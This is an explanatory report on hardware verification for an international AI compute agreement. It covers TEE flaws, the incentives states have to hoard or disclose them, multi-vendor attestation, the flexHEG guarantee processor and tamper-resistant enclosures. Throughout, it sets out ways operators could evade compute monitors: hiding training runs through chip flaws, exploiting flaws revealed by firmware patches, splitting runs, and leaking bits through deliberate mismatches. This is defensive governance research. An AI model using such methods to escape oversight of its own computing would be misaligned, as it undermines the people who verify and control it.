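Intel and AMD don't promise that their chips will resist attacks by someone who can open the server. *TEE Anchor* points out that machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack this way. That is reassuring for a hospital renting a server, but under an agreement on AI the guards would work for the prover, the party that might carry out the attack.

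The physical attacks target the memory of the main processor. They do not reach an H100's own memory, which is inside the chip package, but the H100's sealed mode depends on an Intel or AMD processor. TEE.fail showed that stolen keys could undermine NVIDIA's sealed mode too. One stolen key can also sign reports for machines that have no protection, so a prover might need to break only one processor.

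A firmware update can fix a flaw only if the flaw is in code that the chip can replace. Google's researchers told AMD about the microcode flaw in September 2024, and AMD had a fix for its customers that December. NVIDIA could fix the Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch games console, only in chips it had not yet made, because the flaw was in read-only memory. According to *TEE Anchor*, the Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks exploit the way the processor encrypts memory, which also takes new hardware to change.

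The problem is harder to fix if someone has an AMD chip's root secret, because a firmware update can't restore trust in that chip. AMD's processors, like the H100, tie the attestation key to the firmware version, but the root secret stays the same after an update. Someone who has it can calculate the new version's key and keep running the old firmware.

### Report it or keep it

Suppose a state finds a flaw that lets operators hide large training runs. If it reports the flaw, everyone repairs it and nobody gains, so reporting is worth 0. Keeping it is worth 10 if the rival never finds it. If the rival does find it, and trains a dangerous model unnoticed, the state that kept quiet loses 40. With a chance q that the rival finds the same flaw, keeping it is worth on average

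10(1 − q) − 40q = 10 − 50q

Keeping the flaw secret is therefore worthwhile only if q is below 20 per cent. The payoffs are invented, but researchers have measured how often different people find the same software flaw.

Two studies from 2017 give quite different estimates of how often someone else finds the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of flaws). They found that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of such a stockpile within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and put the overall rate of rediscovery at 12.7 per cent, rising to 21.9 per cent for Google's Android system in 2016 and 2017. More recently, Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, wrote that perhaps a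 third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, now receive more than one report.

| Rate used for q | Source | Value of keeping the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart | +7.2 |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, all products | +3.7 |
| 21.9% | Herr and colleagues, Android | −1.0 |
| About 33% | Bagnall | −6.7 |

None of these rates quite fits this case, because they describe software and mostly count flaws that the second finder made public. Publication would end the first state's advantage without giving it to the rival. A rival's intelligence agency would keep such a flaw secret, so nobody outside the agency can measure how often it finds the same flaws.

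The risk of rediscovery also grows with time, and at 5.7 per cent a year it passes 20 per cent in the fourth year. But Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that in the same data the risk over the first ninety days was below 1 per cent. A state could therefore, at little risk, use a flaw for one secret training run, report it three months later and get some credit for honesty.

*Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Ablon, Herr and colleagues, 2017) describes another argument for keeping flaws secret, which is that if a product has very many, fixing one protects its users only slightly. The argument is weaker for a root of trust, because designers keep it small to leave fewer places for mistakes.

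A government that finds a flaw in ordinary software can sometimes repair its own computers and leave everyone else's exposed. Joint signing prevents this on jointly governed chips, because they would reject a repair that the other approvers hadn't signed, and asking for their signatures would reveal the flaw. To keep the flaw secret, the government would have to leave its own chips exposed too, or isolate them. This makes secrecy less attractive when the flaw allows spying or shutdown, but it doesn't discourage a state that only wants to evade the rules.

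### More finders, more flaws

AI systems have changed both how many flaws people find and how likely two people are to find the same one. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies, including the chip firms NVIDIA and Broadcom, access to an unreleased model that was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities (Anthropic, 2026). By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

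Maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, have seen a similar change. Willy Tarreau, a developer who helps handle the kernel's security reports, said they rose from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most are now correct. Tarreau also said that duplicates, in which two people find the same bug, now occur daily and had never happened before.

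If duplicates are becoming this common, a government should be less confident that a flaw is its own secret. But about five months into Anthropic's project, the security company VulnCheck found only two duplicates marked in its ledger. That count may be low, because only 9.8 per cent of the findings had reached a maintainer, the person most likely to recognise a duplicate. Even so, two out of roughly 2,500 is far below the third at Samba.

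Finding more flaws also doesn't mean that people repair them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reports that, by the company's own count, it had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities in open-source software as of 22 May and knew of 97 that had been patched. A state with access to such a backlog could exploit flaws before anyone repaired them, without hiding any discovery of its own.

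If both sides have equally good AI models for finding flaws in the same open design, each should expect the other to find what it finds, so reporting a flaw becomes safer than hiding it. But a state whose models are a year ahead might find flaws that its rival can't yet detect. Closed firmware would widen that gap, since the vendor's government could more easily obtain the source code.

### What governments do with flaws now

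The United States decides case by case, through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). It covers flaws for which no repair exists, known as zero-days. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how it works:

1. An agency that finds a flaw sends a description to the process's secretariat and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
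2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. They include the NSA and the CIA as well as departments concerned with defending networks.
3. They have five days to say how either choice would affect their work. If they can't agree, they vote.
4. If they choose disclosure, the agency tells the vendor within seven business days. If they keep the flaw, they review the decision every year.

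Agencies can avoid this review for flaws they buy under a non-disclosure agreement or receive from a foreign government on similar terms. The review is a policy that a president can change, although Congress requires reports on it.

US officials have said that the government discloses more than 90 per cent of the flaws it reviews. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* gives the only annual count published under the reporting rule for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). The government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 financial year, including 10 it had considered in earlier years. It did not publish the number it kept secret, so outsiders cannot check the 90 per cent figure. It also doesn't know how many of the 39 the vendors fixed.

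A secret flaw can leak even if no rival discovers it independently. The Washington Times (2017) reports that the NSA had kept flaws in Microsoft's software secret, but they leaked online and were used in WannaCry, a program that locked computers in more than 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. In the payoff example, q should therefore include the chance of theft.

Chinese rules in force since September 2021 require companies to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering it. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, still lists this requirement, and the law firm Linklaters notes that the rules cover hardware. Researchers may not give unpublished details of a flaw to foreigners other than the product's maker.

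*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) found that the ministry shares the reports with China's national computer emergency centre, whose partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. Intelligence officers can therefore learn of a flaw before the vendor has repaired it. Companies have reason to comply. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, the ministry suspended Alibaba's cloud business from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because Alibaba had reported a severe software flaw to the software's maintainers in 2021 but had not promptly told the ministry.

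The evidence on whether the rules help Chinese hackers is ambiguous. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and called this a "likely" result of the rules. *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, by the security company Recorded Future, later counted a fall from 12 zero-days in 2023 to 5 in 2024 and suggested that China might be saving them for a crisis. Analysts have read both the rise and the fall as signs of the same policy. Recorded Future acknowledges that its count may partly reflect the difficulty of detecting and attributing such attacks.

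A Chinese engineer who found a flaw in a shared chip would have to tell Beijing within two days, while an American agency could keep one secret for years with other agencies' approval. Neither government would have to tell the other, so an agreement would need to override both countries' rules.

### A secret flaw and a veto

A hidden flaw becomes more valuable if its finder can also block firmware. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state that can evade the rules on its own chips could add to its advantage by letting everyone else's chips lock down.

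In the payoff example, suppose this raises the gain from an undiscovered flaw from 10 to 40. Keeping it is then worth

40(1 − q) − 40q = 40 − 80q

and pays whenever q is below 50 per cent. Even at Samba's rate of about a third, the state would come out 13 ahead. More frequent rediscovery may discourage ordinary hoarding and still not discourage this.

Letting any one approver extend the old version prevents the lock-down, but it also lets the hoarder preserve the flaw. If another bloc finds the same flaw and proposes a repair, the hoarder can ask for more tests, withhold its signature and extend the faulty version for its own chips, without ever admitting that it was using the flaw. The others would still know about the flaw and could stop believing reports from that version, so hoarding works best for a flaw that nobody else has found.

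### Learning the flaw from its repair

A state can also profit from a flaw that someone else has reported. Suppose three blocs sign version 8 of the firmware to close a hole in version 7, which has three months left before it expires:

1. Two blocs install version 8 promptly and can't go back.
2. The third bloc compares the two versions and works out what the repair changed.
3. It leaves some of its chips on version 7 and uses the hole until that version expires.

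Only the third bloc can now use the flaw, although it did not discover it. Three months is a long time in which to do so. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (2026) cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that intruders struck within 48 hours in 88 per cent of attacks on publicly disclosed flaws in the first half of 2026. Bagnall notes that AI makes it easier to build an attack from a patch, so it matters more that everyone patches at the same time.

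The blocs could agree to reject any report from version 7 after a week or two. This would expose honest delays and most dishonest ones, but it would fail against a flaw like the one in AMD's processors, which lets an old chip pass as updated, or against chips that the third bloc claimed to have lost.

Even a perfectly timed release leaves a period of risk beforehand, because each government has to read the repair before signing it and could exploit the flaw during the review. A short review limits this risk but gives the approvers less time to notice a backdoor in the repair itself.

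### Making disclosure the better choice

Aarne and Petrie propose rewarding attacks on the production process. They also propose giving security researchers randomly chosen sample devices to attack and paying bounties for flaws in the design. Baker and colleagues suggest tests by companies and intelligence agencies, or a public contest run by NIST. These measures can begin before any agreement exists, and choosing the devices at random prevents a vendor from supplying specially prepared chips.

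Let r be the chance that public researchers find the flaw and have it repaired before its finder can use it. In the original example, keeping the flaw is then worth

(1 − r)(10 − 50q)

Public testing reduces the gain from secrecy without making it negative, so a state with little fear of its rival would still keep the flaw secret. But a modest reward could be enough to make it report the flaw. With r at 50 per cent and q at 12.7 per cent, secrecy is worth about 1.8, so a reward worth 2 would outweigh it. A government would care little about money, but it might value extra computing time under the agreement's limits. Money does attract individual researchers, but China would have to let its citizens report to a joint body, and the United States would have to ensure that its export controls did not prevent reporting.

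A legal duty to disclose flaws works better on companies than on states. The European Union (2024) requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a final report due within 14 days of a repair becoming available. Regulators can demand a company's records but can't search an intelligence agency's, and a state caught with a flaw it has long known about can claim to have just found it. The duty would still be worth writing down, because a leaked document or a defector's account would then be evidence of a violation.

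Fixed deadlines for repairs are also hard to meet. DIGITALEUROPE (2019), an industry association, objected to a proposed 90-day limit partly because hardware flaws often require several companies to coordinate. The approvers could prepare for delays by signing a few emergency modes in advance, which would restrict the chip to give engineers time to write a repair. One mode might switch off an optional feature, and another might block the largest training runs. Any two of three blocs could activate a mode for 30 days, but only all three together could renew it. Every mode would have to leave ordinary services running so that two blocs couldn't use it to shut down the third's chips.

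Emergency firmware would not help against an attack like Battering RAM. Baker and colleagues warn that insecure AI chips may have to be replaced, which could take years for a large stock. In the meantime, the states would have to make physical access harder, for instance with the tamper-resistant cameras that Aarne and Petrie propose for watching installed clusters. They should also agree beforehand how much to trust reports from vulnerable chips, because once a flaw is public, the state with the most to hide will argue that its reports are still reliable.

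## Does attestation from several vendors' chips remove the need to trust any one of them?

If rival states share one chip design, any flaw in it is in all their hardware. Each state could instead supply its own chip, with a result accepted only when the chips' outputs match. In the version Aarne and Petrie outline for guarantee processors, two blocs each design and manufacture a processor to the same specification, all data passes through both, and the device locks down if their outputs differ.

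Suppose two processors, one from state P and one from state V, measure how much computing a training run in P has used. If V's processor works properly, any matching total is correct, whatever P has done to its own processor. The same argument works for P, so each side needs to trust only its own chip to get a correct result. A third country needs to believe only that P and V haven't colluded. Aarne and Petrie think the extra cost would be bearable, for example if the security hardware added 10 per cent to the cost of an AI chip instead of 5.

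To avoid having to trust either vendor alone, both chips have to do the calculation, because a second signature on the first chip's report adds much less protection. The CNCF, an industry foundation for cloud software, asks how companies could use the sealed modes of Intel and AMD processors without relying entirely on those vendors' roots of trust (CNCF, 2025). One approach combines the processor's attestation with one from a TPM, which can come from another company. A forger would then need two keys, but a compromised processor could still send the TPM false measurements to sign.

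Comparing outputs is an older idea in software. *N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues, 2006) described a server that runs two versions of a program on every request, with a monitor that compares their behaviour. The versions use separate ranges of memory addresses, so an attack that relies on a particular address can work on only one of them, and the monitor detects the difference. To avoid detection, an attacker has to compromise both versions with the same input.

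*Software Variants for Hardware Trojan Detection and Resilience in COTS Processors* (2021) describes SAFER PATH, a hardware scheme that runs one program on processors from different vendors. But the SAFER PATH prototype used 30 identical cores on one reprogrammable chip, according to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. It therefore tested the comparison method but not the benefit of using different vendors.

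### Correct results and secret data

Using chips from several vendors makes secrets less safe, because any chip that sees the data can leak it. *A CRISPR-Cas-Inspired Mechanism for Detecting Hardware Trojans in FPGA Devices* (2020) notes that comparing versions from several vendors protects only against wrong results.

Suppose each chip has a 10 per cent chance of containing a backdoor, independently of the other. A false result can pass only if both do, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. The chance that at least one of them can leak the data is

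1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent

The same 19 per cent applies to blocking, because one bad chip is enough to cause a mismatch.

| Arrangement | False result can pass | Data can leak | Results can be blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two chips, both must match | 1% | 19% | 19% |
| Three chips, all must match | 0.1% | 27% | 27% |
| Three chips, any two must match | 2.8% | 27% | 2.8% |

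Now add a 5 per cent chance that a single cause, such as a corrupted design tool, compromises every chip at once. With two chips, the chance of a false result rises to

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 6 per cent

Requiring a third chip to match as well reduces this only to 5.1 per cent. Once the chips share a weakness, finding a more independent supplier helps more than adding another chip.

These figures are based on both chips being equally suspect, but V should assume that P has tampered with P's own chip. The chance of a false result is then the chance that P has also compromised V's chip, so P's chip adds nothing to V's confidence. P's chip serves to give P the same confidence. For secrecy, P should assume that V's chip will spy on it and leak data unless something prevents the chip from sending any out.

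If each input has only one valid output, the comparison prevents subliminal channels, because a hidden message would cause a mismatch. P would still have to isolate the chip to stop it from transmitting by radio, through the power supply or through the timing of its replies.

### Splitting the secret

In *A Touch of Evil*, Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017) built a signing device called Myst from 120 tamper-resistant chips. The chips in a group jointly generate a key and sign with it. No chip ever holds the whole key, so no single chip can leak it. Two states could generate and use a root key in much the same way.

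If each chip has an independent chance p of being compromised, the chance that all k chips in a group are compromised is pᵏ. For two chips at 10 per cent each, that is 1 per cent, which is now the chance of key theft as well as forgery. Sharing the key among the chips added less than 1 per cent to the computation for signing and decryption. Two blocs could protect a guarantee processor's attestation key in this way.

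An AI model is much harder to split. Suppose a secret number x is the sum of a, held by one chip, and b, held by another. Each chip can triple its own share without talking to the other. But multiplying x by a second secret number, y = c + d, gives

xy = ac + ad + bc + bd

Multiplying a + b by c + d requires the products ad and bc. If the first chip holds a and c, and the second holds b and d, neither can calculate those products alone, so the chips have to exchange disguised numbers. A model with seven billion parameters needs about seven billion multiplications for each token (a word or part of a word). In 2023 Ye Dong and colleagues reported that three servers running a model of this size on numbers split into shares took about five minutes per token, whereas an ordinary graphics card produces dozens of tokens a second.

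### What rival chips have in common

Chips from rival countries may still depend on the same suppliers. TSMC makes NVIDIA's AI chips, and in 2025 the research firm TechInsights found TSMC silicon in samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C, a leading Chinese AI chip. American and Chinese chip designers have used the same American design software. They also license ready-made circuit blocks, such as memory controllers, and a backdoor in a block would be in every chip that contained it.

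Different suppliers can also make the same mistake. Battering RAM and TEE.fail, two physical attacks from 2025, each worked on both Intel and AMD processors because the two companies encrypt memory in similar ways. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written separately to one specification. Across a million tests, two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more often than independent mistakes would explain. Two guarantee processors built to one specification would run the same risk, and both would share any error in the specification.

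China now makes several processors that could serve as its half of a pair. Huawei claims in a white paper (2025) that its Ascend AI chips have a built-in root of trust that supports secure boot and remote attestation. It says their sealed mode keeps a model and its users' data in memory that the server's administrators cannot read, and clears that memory between users. Unlike NVIDIA with the H100, Huawei treats everything in the server outside the AI chip as untrusted. Huawei also says that an additional feature scrambles data and model weights while the chip uses them, with a slowdown of under 1 per cent for user data alone and about 5 per cent if the weights are included.

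Huawei's Kunpeng server processors use the architecture of the British company Arm. Kunpeng's documentation describes a newer version of the Kunpeng 920 that uses TrustZone, an older Arm feature, to provide sealed virtual machines with memory encryption and attestation. The Kunpeng 950, according to its documentation, uses Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture and can bring attached devices inside the sealed environment. A mistake in Arm's specification could therefore affect Kunpeng as well as Western processors that follow it.

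Hygon, another Chinese maker of server processors, is closer still to an American design. In 2016 AMD licensed its Zen processor technology to joint ventures with a Chinese partner, and Hygon's processors grew out of that deal. A Hygon engineer writing as wojiaohanliyang (2024), in *2nd patchset for CSV3*, lists three generations of the company's sealed mode:

| Processor | Sealed mode | Protection |
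|---|---|---|
| Hygon 2 | CSV1 | Encrypts each virtual machine's memory with the Chinese algorithm SM4 |
| Hygon 3 | CSV2 | Also encrypts the machine's registers |
| Hygon 5 | CSV3 | Also stops the host from reading or writing the machine's memory |

The first two have interfaces compatible with AMD's equivalents. Kernel documentation by Jiang describes a separate secure processor that manages the keys, as AMD's design does. Hygon is still developing the attestation. In July, wojiaohanliyang (2025), in *Hygon*, proposed adding measurements taken while a virtual machine is running.

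Pairing AMD with Hygon would give less independence than their different countries of origin suggest, because any flaw in the technology AMD licensed to Hygon could be in both companies' chips. Their compatible interfaces don't prove, however, that the circuits are the same. An NVIDIA chip and a Huawei Ascend would be a better pair, although Huawei advertises that Ascend runs PyTorch and vLLM, which people also use on NVIDIA's chips.

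### Why correct chips can disagree

Guarantee processors are fairly easy to compare, because hashes, signatures and counts use whole numbers and come out the same on any working chip. AI chips mostly calculate with rounded numbers, and the result depends on the order of additions. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

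Different chips add numbers in different orders. The A100, an older NVIDIA chip, adds eight products to a running total in one step when using a common 16-bit number format, and other chips may group them differently. The order also depends on software, for instance on how many requests it processes together. The two states could accept answers that are close but not identical, but Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, warns that a cheat could hide messages or extra computation in the differences they allow.

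One solution is to impose the same order on every chip. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, did this with a software library called RepOps. Verde itself is a way to settle disputes between companies that run the same job for a customer:

1. Each company sends hashes of its model at several points during training.
2. The referee finds the first interval in which the hashes differ. The companies rerun that interval with more frequent hashes, until only one training step is in dispute.
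3. They do the same for the operations within that step, such as matrix multiplications.
4. The referee recalculates the first disputed operation and sees who was wrong.

The customer gets the right answer if at least one company is honest, and the referee needs only a small computer. If the companies keep 20 checkpoints at each level, they rerun less than 6 per cent of the training. But the referee has to see the inputs to the disputed operation, which a state training a secret model would not want to show its rival.

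Fixing the order slows the chips down because they can do less work in parallel. Arun and colleagues measured the extra time for two versions of Llama, an open language model:

| Model and NVIDIA chip | Running the model | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama 1B, A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
| Llama 8B, A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

Running every job twice adds to this overhead, but the total is still far below that of a cryptographic proof, which takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the job itself. However, these tests used 32-bit numbers, whereas AI developers usually work with 16 bits or fewer. At its peak, an A100 performs 19.5 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second and 312 trillion 16-bit ones, so the overhead of switching to RepOps could be much higher than the table suggests. Each test also used a single chip, and all the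 chips were NVIDIA's. A separate demonstration matched results between processors and graphics chips for some Llama models, but it doesn't show that an NVIDIA chip and an Ascend would match.

The alternative is to let each chip run normally and have the checker imitate its rounding. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces the intermediate results that four types of NVIDIA chip would produce when running a small language model, Qwen3-4B. In the most complicated part of the model, the emulator matched all 71 million values bit for bit. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) also reports exact matches with NVIDIA's closed matrix library on the H100 and the newer GB200 and GB300.

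This method does not slow the prover's chips, but the prover has to record the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how it divided the work between chips, and how many requests it processed together. The verifier can recalculate a random sample. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, checking 3,200 gives a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false one. Cankaya estimates that such checks would take tens to hundreds of processors running continuously.

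A Chinese processor could in principle check an NVIDIA chip in this way. To check an Ascend chip, someone would first have to measure how it rounds. The emulator also covers only running a model, not training one, and some training software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Developers can avoid such software, but the verifier would have to require them to do so.

### Who builds the comparator?

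A comparator has to check whether the two chips' outputs match. One built by P could report false matches, while one built by V could report false mismatches or leak the results. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their design still needs to protect the comparator with an enclosure both sides trust, perhaps made of nested casings from different blocs.

The comparator can at least be very simple, since even a 1970s processor could compare two hashes. A related research design, TrustGuard, puts a checking device between an untrusted processor and the outside world. The device repeats the processor's arithmetic before letting any output through, and its circuit takes only 3,543 lines of code to describe, according to Cankaya.

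Cankaya would have P, V and a third party each supply a computer that checks the others' outputs, so there would be no single comparator. Nothing would leave the room unless all three outputs matched. Optical splitters could give every computer a copy of the same signals.

Inspectors would have to examine the wiring that copies the input as carefully as the comparator. If P could send V's chip a harmless job while P's own AI chips ran a forbidden one, both checking chips would report accurately on the harmless job instead of the forbidden one.

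### Signal's three kinds of enclave

The messaging service Signal already splits trust between vendors for its users' recovery keys. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes its system, SVR3, which lets people who lose their phones recover a key with a short PIN. SVR3 divides the secret between sealed environments (enclaves) on three types of hardware: Intel's SGX in Microsoft's cloud, AMD's SEV-SNP in Google's, and Amazon's Nitro in Amazon's own. Each group of servers deletes its part after a fixed number of PIN guesses.

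An attacker has to break all three types of chip to take a secret, according to Signal's *SecureValueRecovery2* project page. The servers cost a quarter of a cent per user per year, and recovering a key takes about a third of a second. By July 2024 Signal had deployed an initial version to millions of users and was still rolling out the full system.

Connell and colleagues designed SVR3 to resist a dishonest Signal employee, a cloud company with physical access to its own servers, and outside hackers. They assume an attacker is unlikely to find flaws in all three enclave types before the vendors fix the first one. The Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks weaken that assumption, because an attacker with access to servers in both Microsoft's and Google's clouds might have only Nitro left to break.

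The three hardware vendors and three cloud companies are all American, so a rival government would count them as one party. Signal also writes the software for all three enclaves and for the users' phones. SVR3 is good evidence that splitting a small secret between vendors is cheap and practical at scale, but it was never meant to satisfy a state that distrusts the whole American industry.

### When one side forces a mismatch

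SVR3 needs all three groups of servers to recover a key. Signal accepts this because it values secrecy over availability, and most users still have a copy of the secret on their phones. Cox and colleagues likewise count it as a success if their server shuts down instead of being broken into. A state would not count it as a success if its data centres stopped working. If mismatched outputs lock the device, either bloc can disable it by making its own chip produce a wrong output, which a shared root of trust must not allow.

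With three chips, the states could accept any result produced by at least two of them. No bloc could then veto a result alone, but the third chip's supplier would have the deciding vote whenever P's and V's chips gave different results, as a third firmware signer would.

A safer response to a mismatch is to let the AI chips keep running and mark the result as unverified until someone finds the cause. If the calculations are exactly reproducible, investigators can find the first step where the results diverged, as in Verde, and identify which chip was wrong. The state that supplied it could still blame a faulty part or a cosmic ray, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on how many errors to tolerate.

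They would want a low limit, because V's chip could also send messages through deliberate errors. Cankaya counts one leaked bit per fault. V could learn more if it saw which result had failed, because choosing which of 1,024 results to spoil conveys ten bits. P could insist that V learn only once a day whether all the results had matched. This would limit the leak to one bit a day but could delay the discovery of a real violation by up to a day.

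## Can a jointly built module outside the AI chip replace trust in the chip's vendor?

Two states could also jointly design and build a separate module that checks what the AI chip does, so that neither has to trust the chip. The module would sit next to the chip or on the cables that connect it to other chips.

An AI chip has to be among the fastest in the world, so companies make it with the newest technology and guard its design closely. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, know of no way to prove that two finished cutting-edge chips are identical. A module mostly has to count, compute hashes, encrypt data and occasionally repeat a calculation, so it can be slower and much simpler. Older factories could make many of its parts, and rivals could supervise such a factory together. The same module could monitor chips already in use, whoever made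 them.

Simplicity also helps attackers. Harack and colleagues point out that a relatively unsophisticated attacker might manage to alter a simple chip made with old technology. A module that is easy to audit therefore needs strong protection after the audit.

### The guarantee processor and what it sees

The most detailed design is flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), which grew out of a concept by Dalrymple. An early specification, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), required instructions to pass through a "compliance processor" before the AI chip could load them. Petrie and colleagues developed this into the guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and the outside world. A secure enclosure holds the processor, the chip and the chip's memory. The processor could sign a statement that a model was trained with less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the model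 or the exact amount.

Petrie and Aarne list five kinds of data it could use. Each has a weakness if the AI chip or its operator is dishonest.

| Data | What it can reveal | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Memory contents | The model and its intermediate results | An operator might feed the module false data on the way |
| Instructions | What the chip was told to calculate | The chip may do something else |
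| Network traffic | How chips work together | Misses work inside a chip or a closely linked group |
| Performance counters | How many operations the chip did | The untrusted chip supplies the numbers |
| Power use | The rough type and amount of work | Too coarse to identify a calculation |

They favour an "interlock", a component on the main path for data entering and leaving the AI chip. If there is no other path, the chip can remain a black box. The interlock can also encrypt all outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it, which prevents an operator from secretly adding other chips to a cluster.

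An interlock close to the chip has to be very fast. Petrie and Aarne assume that encrypting and authenticating a byte takes about 75 operations. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so protecting b bytes a second takes a share of

75b / (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

of that capacity. The share is about 0.5 per cent for the link to the wider network (128 gigabytes a second), 3 per cent for the links between neighbouring chips (900 gigabytes) and 11 per cent for the chip's memory (3,000 gigabytes). Dedicated circuits could do this work, but a module that handles such speeds can't be very old or very simple. Petrie and Aarne would ideally leave the fast work to other hardware, while the guarantee processor controls the keys and reads data from a buffer. Even so, they would like it to have about 1/192 of the computing power of one of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, so that it can recheck samples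 of the chip's work.

Modules on different chips have to combine their counts to measure a large training run. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the results to another, which does 1,000 more and sends them back. If each module kept only a running total, the first would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. In Petrie and Aarne's design, each module therefore keeps a separate count for every contributing chip and attaches the list to whatever it sends. The receiving module keeps the higher of the two figures for each chip, which gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the list takes up about 30 megabytes.

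An operator could still try to split a large run into smaller ones by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back as ordinary data. To slow this down, the modules could hold unexplained data for three months unless an auditor had vouched for it. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run, a model that needed 10²⁷ would take ten runs, and the nine waits between them would total more than two years.

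### Built in or added later

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add these functions to AI chips.

| Version | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Built into the chip or its circuit board | Hardest to bypass, with the best access to data | Needs the chip designer's help and can't cover existing chips |
| Retrofitted | Covers existing chips, and other companies can build it | Easier to disconnect or deceive |
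| New firmware for existing parts | Quick to deploy | The vendor has to sign it, and outsiders can't easily audit it |
| Software in the chip's sealed mode | Quickest to deploy | Weak against physical attack, and the operator can run other software instead |

The last two rely on the vendor's own root of trust. Building the module into the AI chip would bring back the problem of auditing a cutting-edge chip. Rivals who want to avoid trusting the vendor therefore have the most reason to choose a retrofitted module, even though it is easier to bypass.

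Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising part for outsiders to replace. It handles traffic between a chip and the rest of the data centre, and Amazon already fits its own cards in NVIDIA's 72-chip racks. But the chips within a rack exchange data over separate links that bypass the card. The largest training runs would still send traffic through the card, because they need many racks. A single rack, at its peak speed for 8-bit numbers, would take nearly nine years to do 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning a model, however, could be done on one rack, without the data exchanged between its chips passing through the card.

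The card could look for such work by reading the chips' memory and recalculating random samples. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated operator might falsify what the card reads. When they wrote in April 2025, NVIDIA's sealed mode also blocked other companies' devices from reading the memory, so using the card with that mode might require a change by NVIDIA, even if the card replaced trust in NVIDIA.

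Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside project to develop a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their figures for its parts add up to somewhere between 40 and 90 person-years, or more if the checks are sophisticated:

| Part | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor, including a study of existing options | 12–44 |
| Recording and verifying the chip's calculations | About 24 |
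| Automated checks against the agreed rules | 4 for basic ones, at least 10 more for sophisticated ones |

If the parts fit easily into existing systems, deployment could happen within two to four years. Building flexHEG into the chips would take longer. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change all the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

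The cost is modest for a government. The time estimates cover engineering but not the time rival governments would need to convince themselves the result was safe. AVNG, the Russian-built plutonium detector, took about eight years just to reach a demonstration.

### The secure enclosure

The agreement determines how strong the enclosure has to be. If the module only reports, a tamper-evident enclosure is enough, because the verifier has to detect tampering but not prevent it. If the module enforces rules, the enclosure has to disable the AI chip before the operator can bypass the module.

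In one common design, a thin conductor winds through the walls and a circuit measures its resistance or capacitance. Drilling through them changes the reading. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, unusual voltages and sudden changes in temperature, and a battery keeps them working if someone cuts the power.

The wall can also act as a physically unclonable function, with the signing key derived from the conductor's electrical properties. Damaging the wall then destroys the key, without needing a battery. But generating the key might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, whereas active sensors respond in milliseconds.

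When the sensors detect tampering, the enclosure can erase its keys. The chip can then no longer sign reports, which is enough for an agreement based on reporting. An operator who only wants the computing power could still use the chip. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne suggest three ways to destroy it:

- Capacitors send a surge of electricity through it. This suits retrofitted enclosures.
- Thousands or millions of antifuses, links that connect permanently under high voltage, make the circuit unusable. The designer has to build these into the chip.
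- Nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, melts part of the chip. This is the most experimental option.

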